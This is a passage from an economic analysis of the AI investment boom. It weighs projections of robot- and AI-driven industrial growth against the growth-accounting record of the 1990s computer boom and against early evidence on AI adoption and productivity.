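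Money may limit the companies long before the world's resources do. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI spender to announce a cut within six months.

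Once AI companies spend more than they earn, they need other people's savings, which could displace investment in the rest of the economy. Jefferies reports that the extra interest companies pay on their bonds has risen noticeably. If borrowers in every industry face such a rise, some will cancel projects. But Jefferies attributes the rise to concern about the risks of financing AI, and it does not report that other companies have invested less.

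### How quickly the supplying industries could grow

On these growth paths, making more chips would require more of nearly everything else by the early or middle 2030s. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly AI could supply these other inputs. They expect physical production to speed up more slowly than AI research, partly because they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, whereas AI algorithms take a year or less.

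In the first of three stages that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. It could, for instance, guide an inexperienced electrician through each step of wiring a data centre. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are two to six times as productive as the average, and that AI could bring most people close to the best. Firms would also be better run, and the manual workforce could roughly double as people who had lost office jobs joined it. The two researchers think these changes together might raise physical output about tenfold.

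This stage matters most for chips in the near term because it needs no new robots, but the tenfold estimate is probably too high for the first few years. One reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since many office workers would prefer unemployment or a basic income to working on a building site. Another thought the gap between average and excellent workers might be larger than estimated, which would increase the gain. A more basic problem is that better workers still need machines and materials. With Erdil and Barnett's labour elasticity of 0.6, ten times as much effective labour with the same equipment would raise output only about fourfold.

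In the second stage, robots build factories that make more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect it to double in about a year with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology. They also expect robots to become cheaper as production grows. They guess that the stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

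Suppose the growth rate of the number of robots doubles after every three doublings of that number. If the first three doublings take three years, there are then eight times as many robots. The next three doublings take 18 months and the three after that take nine months, so there are 512 times as many robots after five years and three months. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, there are 32 times as many after five years. These figures are calculated from the assumptions and are not forecasts. They ignore shortages of land and materials.

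The third stage relies on very small machines, which could copy themselves faster because small objects are quicker to build. For the maximum speed, Davidson and Hadshar use both fruit flies and rats as comparisons; rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. One reader objected that evolution need not produce the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. We can't learn much about chips from either comparison, because no animal has to make anything like an extreme-ultraviolet machine to reproduce.

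Energy gives a firmer reason for doubt. Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can generate the energy to make new ones. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels can double at best about every eight months. Doubling would take longer if the panels also had to power robots or chips. One reply was that no law of physics sets the energy payback time at a year, and that duckweed, a floating plant, grows much faster on sunlight. That is a good answer about the distant limit, but a factory built with today's panels would still be constrained by their payback time.

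### An estimate from the accounts of industry

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time from better data. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. To make more aluminium, for example, a smelter needs more ore and electricity, so the power company needs more turbines, and the turbine maker needs more aluminium. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

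Binder applies this method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He assumes that machines do all the work and that the only new technology is AI that can do human cognitive work and operate robots. Output then doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvests half of its output doubles every 20 months.

Robots and computer chips are a small part of output in this economy. Even if they cost ten times as much, growth would hardly change. Most of the output is machinery, materials, energy and factories, while services such as medicine or babysitting need not grow at all. Growth would be much broader than a boom in chips, but it would leave out a large part of what people now buy.

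In Binder's account of the transition from today's economy, investors would first outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people for a while. Total production would take several years to double. The bidding and price rises are close to what has happened in the memory market, where the cause is demand for data centres rather than for robots.

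He answers the objection about scarce minerals by noting that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Giving up fossil fuels would matter more and would bring the doubling time closer to two years. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people could move from the other 19 tasks to that one. This matches the ceiling when firms cannot substitute one task for another at all, and it assumes that everyone can do the remaining task. A table of 402 industries also cannot show a shortage at a single company such as ASML.

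The largest assumption is that capable robots arrive soon after capable AI. Binder argues that machines controlled remotely by people have done skilled physical work for decades, so the missing part is intelligence rather than hardware. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on economic growth, shows how long automation of physical work could lag if it is harder to automate than thinking. In its numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive task after about 12 years and the physical one after 92.

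The numbers are illustrative, and the assumed growth rate is far below the recent one. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has since 2022, the same formula would give about 2 and 15 years for the two dates. But that pace requires the supply of chips to grow rapidly, which would be hard to sustain for 15 years without robots to help build them.

Once robots worked well, companies would have a strong reason to buy them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) more cautiously estimates just under six months for a $100,000 robot. The robots would earn less as they became common and wages fell. A short payback time also indicates only strong demand, and factories might take much longer to make the robots.

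Electricity supply would probably grow more slowly than the supply of robots or chips, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. In Binder's simulation, electricity supply takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then kept doubling every two years, while AI's use started at 1% of supply and doubled every year, AI would use all of the electricity after about 11 years. If supply stayed at today's level, that would take about seven years.

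## Whether gains from computing have spread beyond the industries that make it

The United States has already had one boom in which chips improved very quickly and companies in every industry bought them. From 1995 to about 2004, output per hour of work grew roughly twice as fast as over the previous two decades. Economists argued for years about how much of this speedup came from computers and whether the gains spread much beyond the computer industry.

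### The three-part accounting

They split the growth of labour productivity into parts. One is TFP growth in making computers and chips, where the same workers and factories turn out more computing power than before. Another is capital deepening in the industries that buy the machines, as when an insurance clerk with a faster computer handles more claims in an hour. A third is TFP growth in those same industries beyond what the extra machines explain, which a retailer might get by reorganising its warehouses around computerised stock records. The accounts also include other kinds of capital and workers' education and experience.

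Economists tend to reserve the word "spillover" for growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in the industries that buy computers, because the buyers have already paid for whatever the machines do. By that definition, it is not a spillover when an insurer buys computers and its clerks handle claims faster. But the extra output appears in insurance, so capital deepening (more capital per worker) should count as a gain outside the chip industry. Some of the disagreement over whether gains from computing have spread is about this definition.

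Computer capital's contribution to growth in output per hour worked is its share of total income multiplied by the growth of that capital per hour worked. Nobody can observe what a company's computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, inferred it from what it cost to own them. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30% of its value a year to depreciation and another 34% to falling computer prices, and investors wanted a return of about 4%. A computer therefore had to earn about 68% of its value in a year to be worth owning.

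This method assumes, without testing, that computers earned a normal return. If companies bought computers they didn't need, the accounts would still credit those computers with a normal return, and the waste would appear as weak TFP growth in the industries that bought them.

Oliner and Sichel estimated chipmakers' productivity growth from prices. If chip prices collapse while wages and materials cost about the same, chipmakers must be getting much more out of their inputs, or they would go out of business. By this measure, TFP in semiconductors grew by about 45% a year in 1996–99. Chips were worth only about 0.9% of business output, so this added about 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That is a lot for such a small industry, but it also shows how an industry's size limits how much its own productivity growth can add to the total.

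### The evidence in 2000

Oliner and Sichel, who both worked at the Federal Reserve Board, compared the first half of the 1990s with the second. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.61% to 2.66% a year, an acceleration of 1.05 points:

| Source of the acceleration | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment per hour | 0.46 |
| TFP growth in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
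| TFP growth in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.04 |
| Workers' education and experience | −0.13 |
| TFP growth in all other business | 0.32 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than 1.05 because of rounding.)

The first two rows account for about two thirds of the acceleration, and the larger is for companies that used the equipment. The 0.32 in the last row could include spillovers from computing, but it is a residual, so it would also include anything else that made business more efficient.

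Oliner and Sichel roughly estimated the gains from one candidate, online shopping and trading. Generous estimates put e-commerce at $135 billion in 1999. If selling online saved a tenth of the cost, the saving was about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, that adds much less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that computers had not done much for the companies using them. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he found that productivity growth was 1.35 percentage points higher in 1995–99 than in 1972–95, and he attributed 0.54 points of the increase to the business cycle. When output grows unusually fast, firms at first get by with their existing staff, so hours rise only about three quarters as much as output. This temporarily raises productivity without any improvement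 in technology.

That left a trend acceleration of 0.81 points. Changes in how statisticians measured prices, together with a slightly more skilled workforce, explained 0.19 of it. Computer capital accounted for 0.33 of the remaining 0.62 and TFP growth in making computers and their chips for the other 0.29, so TFP growth in the rest of the economy contributed nothing to the acceleration.

The result looked worse when Gordon removed durable manufacturing, the 12% of the economy that makes long-lasting goods such as machinery, vehicles and electronics. In the other 88%, the trend had accelerated by 0.24 points, but by only 0.05 points after the same adjustments. The extra computers alone should have added more than 0.05 points, so TFP growth must have slowed. Yet that 88% included trade, finance and other services, which had about three quarters of all computers.

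Gordon thought computing had run into diminishing returns because people's time is fixed. A faster processor does not help someone type faster. Much internet use replaced older ways of doing the same things, such as ordering from a catalogue. Bookshops built websites largely to defend their sales against Amazon, and some office workers used their employer's fast connection to shop.

His estimate for the computer industry itself was very close to that of Oliner and Sichel. The disagreement was mainly about the cycle, which they had not tried to separate from the trend because it is so difficult in the middle of an expansion. Since Gordon found no cyclical effect in manufacturing, all of it had to come out of the figures for the rest of the economy. If the true effect there was half as large, the trend would have been about 0.3 points higher, which is roughly what computer capital contributed.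 The slowdown in TFP growth would then more or less disappear. (This is a rough calculation and not one from either paper.)

Data on individual industries gave some support to the optimists. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002), Kevin Stiroh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the industries using information technology most heavily had larger productivity gains than the others. Industries that made the technology or used it intensively accounted for nearly all of the national acceleration in productivity growth. These findings make it unlikely that users gained nothing, but they do not show whether the gains exceeded what users paid for the technology.

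### How the answer changed

The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession were then close to a test of both views. Productivity growth increased again, though it should have fallen back if the revival had been mainly cyclical or had depended on computer investment, which almost stopped growing.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) compare the periods in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*. Their figures cover the private economy, including the services people get from their own homes and appliances, so they differ a little from those above. All rows except the last are in percentage points a year.

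| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.49 | 2.70 | 3.09 |
| Information technology capital per hour | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| TFP growth in making information technology | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Workers' education and experience | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in the rest of the economy | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
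| Information technology's share of growth | 43% | 59% | 33% |

Making and using information technology accounts for nearly 80% of the acceleration in productivity growth in the late 1990s, but only about a quarter of the difference in productivity growth between 1973–95 and 2000–05. Even so, a third of productivity growth came from investment in information technology, which made up less than 5% of output.

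The figure for other capital after 2000 is large partly because hours worked fell slightly, which left more capital for each hour even though companies were not investing faster. Jorgenson and colleagues expected this effect to end once employment recovered.

TFP growth outside information technology, the row most relevant to spillovers, rose in both periods. One explanation is that companies needed several years to reorganise around the computers they had bought in the 1990s. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found reasons to doubt that this fully explained the rise. Across industries, computer investment was correlated with productivity gains in the 1990s but not after 2000. The industries whose profits had fallen most sharply by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterwards, which suggests that cost-cutting contributed.

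They also tried counting investments that the official accounts left out, such as the time and money companies spend on reorganising. This made the late 1990s look better, because companies were producing more of these assets than the statistics recorded, and made the years after 2000 look worse. Some of the apparent spillover may therefore have begun earlier than the table suggests. However, TFP outside information technology grew by 1.05% a year in 1959–73, when few companies had computers, so computers are not needed to explain a rate of 0.77%.

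Economists' view of computers changed along with the figures. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers accounted for only 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27% annual growth in output in 1980–92. This did not puzzle them, because computers were still a tiny part of the capital stock. By 2000 they considered information technology central to the revival, and other researchers soon agreed.

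Official statistics were slow to show the productivity revival. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown by 0.8% in 1996. It revised the figure to 1.9% a year later, and to 2.7% by 2007. The first estimate therefore showed no sign of the revival more than a year after it began. The Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.2% in 1997 to 2.7% in 2001, which proved too optimistic about the long run.

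Jorgenson and colleagues were also too optimistic. Their central projection for the decade after 2005 was growth of 2.5% a year, with a pessimistic case of about 1.4%, and actual growth was much closer to the pessimistic case. In a Cato Institute volume on the slowdown, Jorgenson, Ho and Jon Samuels later studied 65 industries and described slow growth returning from the mid-2000s. Chips kept improving throughout, so better computing was not enough to keep the rest of the economy growing quickly.

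### Cheaper machines and uneven suppliers

The revival lasted only about a decade. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) covers a much longer period, 1954 to 1990, and all equipment instead of just computers. Its quality-adjusted equipment prices, largely the work of Robert Gordon, fell about 3% a year relative to the prices of consumer goods.

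In their model, some technological progress makes all production more efficient, and some makes new equipment better or cheaper to produce. When equipment gets cheaper, every industry can buy more of it with the same savings. In the long run, this raises annual growth in output per hour by the rate of improvement in equipment, multiplied by equipment's share of income and divided by labour's share. With shares of 17% and 70%, an improvement of 3% a year adds about 0.7 percentage points. Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year in their data, so progress in equipment accounts for roughly 60% of that growth.

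That figure is much larger than the computer industry's own contribution in any of the tables above because it includes the machines that other industries bought in response to lower prices. It depends heavily on how well the price index captures quality. It also covers tractors and machine tools, not just computers, so it supports the idea that cheaper capital goods raise growth across the economy more than it supports any claim specific to chips.

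Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson reached a less encouraging result in *Bottlenecks: Sectoral Imbalances and the US Productivity Slowdown* (2023). They argue that to innovate, an industry needs improvements from several suppliers at once. A company developing an electric aircraft, for instance, gains little from much better flight computers if batteries hardly improve.

They tested this with data on US manufacturing industries' purchases from one another, the patents each industry cites, TFP growth and patenting. For each industry, they calculated its suppliers' average rate of progress and how much that rate varied between suppliers. Industries whose suppliers progressed more unevenly had slower TFP growth and fewer innovations, even when the suppliers' average progress was the same. An industry therefore gains more from two suppliers that each improve by 5% than from one that improves by 10%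 and one that does not improve.

Suppliers' rates of progress became much more uneven between 1977–87 and 1997–2007, partly because electronics improved so rapidly. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the unevenness had stayed at its 1977–87 level. This estimate applies a correlation across industries to manufacturing as a whole, and something else may have caused both the unevenness and the slow growth. Even if unevenness does slow growth, better chips can still have a positive net effect, because a supplier that improves faster raises the average rate of progress as well as the spread.

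If they are right, an AI boom confined to chips and software would do less for other industries than the same amount of progress spread more evenly. That would also be a reason to direct AI labour to suppliers that are falling behind, such as makers of batteries or transformers. This is consistent with Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, because cheaper computers can make every industry more productive even if each still needs something else before it can innovate.

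### The AI boom in the same accounts

Chip industry sales are growing fast (by a forecast 44% this year at TSMC), but higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher productivity. In the 1990s, economists inferred from steeply falling chip prices that manufacturers had become more efficient. In 2026, memory makers have been earning far more from only slightly larger shipments, because a shortage has pushed up prices. Inferring productivity from prices today would therefore wrongly suggest that productivity in memory manufacturing had collapsed.

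Oliner and Sichel had worried about the opposite problem, that weak demand in Asia and Latin America might have pushed chip prices down in 1997 and 1998 without any gain in efficiency. But Intel's profit margin rose from 20% in the first half of the 1990s to 25% in the second, so weak demand was probably not the main reason prices fell. A similar correction for the current shortage would need data on changes in memory makers' costs as well as their prices.

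Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. When those factories become more efficient, the gain counts toward Taiwanese and South Korean productivity. American companies design many of the chips, so the United States still gets part of the gain from the first channel, but a smaller part than it did when more of the manufacturing was domestic.

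The same issue affects the most widely quoted figures on AI and American growth. In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis later estimated that AI-related investment contributed almost one percentage point, or 39%, of growth over the first three quarters.

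Neither figure subtracts imported equipment. GDP measures what a country produces, so if a company spends $100 billion on servers and $80 billion of that goes on imports, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP by only $20 billion. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that after subtracting imports, AI investment had added almost nothing to US growth in 2025. Other estimates that subtract imports are higher, at up to half a percentage point. The estimates differ largely because economists attribute different imports to AI, since customs data don't record what a server is for.

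Furman also warned against taking the 92% literally. Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have invested more. He guessed that this might have made up about half of the lost growth.

All of these figures measure spending on AI, not what AI does once companies have it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. The growth accounts of the 1990s instead based the contribution of equipment on how much it earned. If, for example, AI computing equipment earned 1% of US business income and its quantity per hour worked doubled in a year, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth, because the accounts measure growth in logarithms, in which a doubling is about 69%. That is a little more than all computer hardware added in 1996–99.

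But the calculation again assumes that the equipment produces enough income to cover its cost. AI companies still depend on investors for much of their spending, and some of their chips run experiments for models that don't exist yet. If the equipment is not yet producing 1% of income, it is not adding the 0.7 points either. Raising this doubt in 2000 required an analysis like Gordon's, which looked for the gains among the buyers of computers.

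### What the buyers have gained so far

The third channel requires companies outside the AI industry to use AI well. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of US firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use it by about the beginning of 2031. The survey asks about use in any part of the business, so a company that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. An earlier version of the question asked only about use in producing goods or services, and roughly 10% of firms said yes in the autumn of 2025, so the jump to 18% came largely from the new wording. Most firms are small and large firms use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it.

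Productivity statistics are weak evidence either way. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%, faster than the average in either part of the 1995–2005 revival. But growth over the year to that quarter was only 1.9%. Quarterly growth often swings by this much, and the revisions to the 1996 figures show that even estimates of a full year's growth can change a lot later. The reports from executives who saw no effect on their own firms' productivity are some evidence that AI had not yet raised productivity much.

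Software development is a better place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, estimate that AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and there was no matching increase in downloads.

Programmers were thus producing up to 2.8 times as much by one measure, while 1.3 times as much reached the public. The formula for bottlenecks gives almost exactly this 30% increase if coding is half of the work behind a release and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. It also fits if the elasticity is 0.5 and coding is a little over a third of the work. Ordinary bottlenecks such as testing, design and review are therefore enough to explain the gap,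 though the match can't be used to estimate either number, since different values fit.

Some of the extra code may also be worth less, which was the problem with Anthropic's count of lines of code.

The lack of extra downloads suggests that customer demand is a limit. As in Gordon's argument about the internet, people have only so many hours to use new software, and a new app may simply take users from an old one. But downloads are an incomplete measure. A company may save a lot of money by writing a program for its own staff that nobody downloads, and AI makes programs tailored to one user cheaper. Software could also improve without being downloaded more. The result is a good reason not to treat growth in coding activity as growth in output, but it doesn't measure the value of AI-written software.

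The costs may also be coming before the benefits. Michael Kiley, another economist at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated in 1999 that the disruption of installing and learning to use computers had reduced output growth by 0.27 percentage points a year since 1985. Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated, because his method treated training and support as temporary costs, when computer systems need both for as long as they run. Companies now paying staff to redesign their work around AI agents could likewise look less productive in the meantime, and might never recover the cost if the next generation of agents needs a different design.

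### What the record says about more capable AI

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching explosion in earlier data. His growth model has two kinds of input, information and everything else (the conventional inputs). If information can easily replace the conventional inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, then cheaper computing accounts for a rising share of the economy and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, the conventional inputs hold growth back.

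The model implies several trends that should be visible well before the explosion. For example, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and capital should earn a rising share of income. Nordhaus checked seven such predictions against decades of US data, and five failed, including the ones about productivity and wages. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock did rise as predicted, but so slowly that extrapolating them put the singularity no earlier than about 2100.

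His tests were sensible, but they detect a broad explosion better than one that begins inside the AI industry. In the four-sector model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, if AI does little work outside research, AI labour can grow thousands of times over before output doubles. An economy on that path would fail the productivity and wage tests until very late. Most of his data also predate companies' use of large language models.

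The computer boom is most informative about mechanisms that do not depend on what the machines can do. Firms that buy computers need time to reorganise, national accounts miss much of the investment this takes, and official figures can be wrong for more than a year about whether productivity is rising or falling. There is no obvious reason why better AI would change any of this, though AI agents might do some of the reorganising themselves.

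The record of past computing is a much weaker guide to how large the gains from AI would be than to whether they would spread. Past computers took over calculation, record-keeping and communication, and people went on doing almost everything else. Making and using information technology contributed about one and a half percentage points a year to growth in 1995–2000, when nearly every job still needed a person. If AI could do most jobs without one, the share of income going to computing equipment could rise many times over. Growth accounting multiplies the growth of that equipment by its income share, so the same growth in equipment would then contribute much more to the economy's growth. The method can measure the share after it has risen but cannot predict how far it will rise.

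Nordhaus points out that when the price of computing falls, spending on it rises as a share of the economy only if customers increase their purchases by more than the price has dropped. He found that they did not do so for older information technology. The same test is easy to apply to AI over the next few years. Spending on AI has been rising steeply even as the price of a given capability falls, which is the pattern an intelligence explosion would need. But spending on computers also rose steeply as prices fell in the 1990s, when most companies were still buying their first networks, and computers' share of US business income has since fallen below its level before the dot-com boom.
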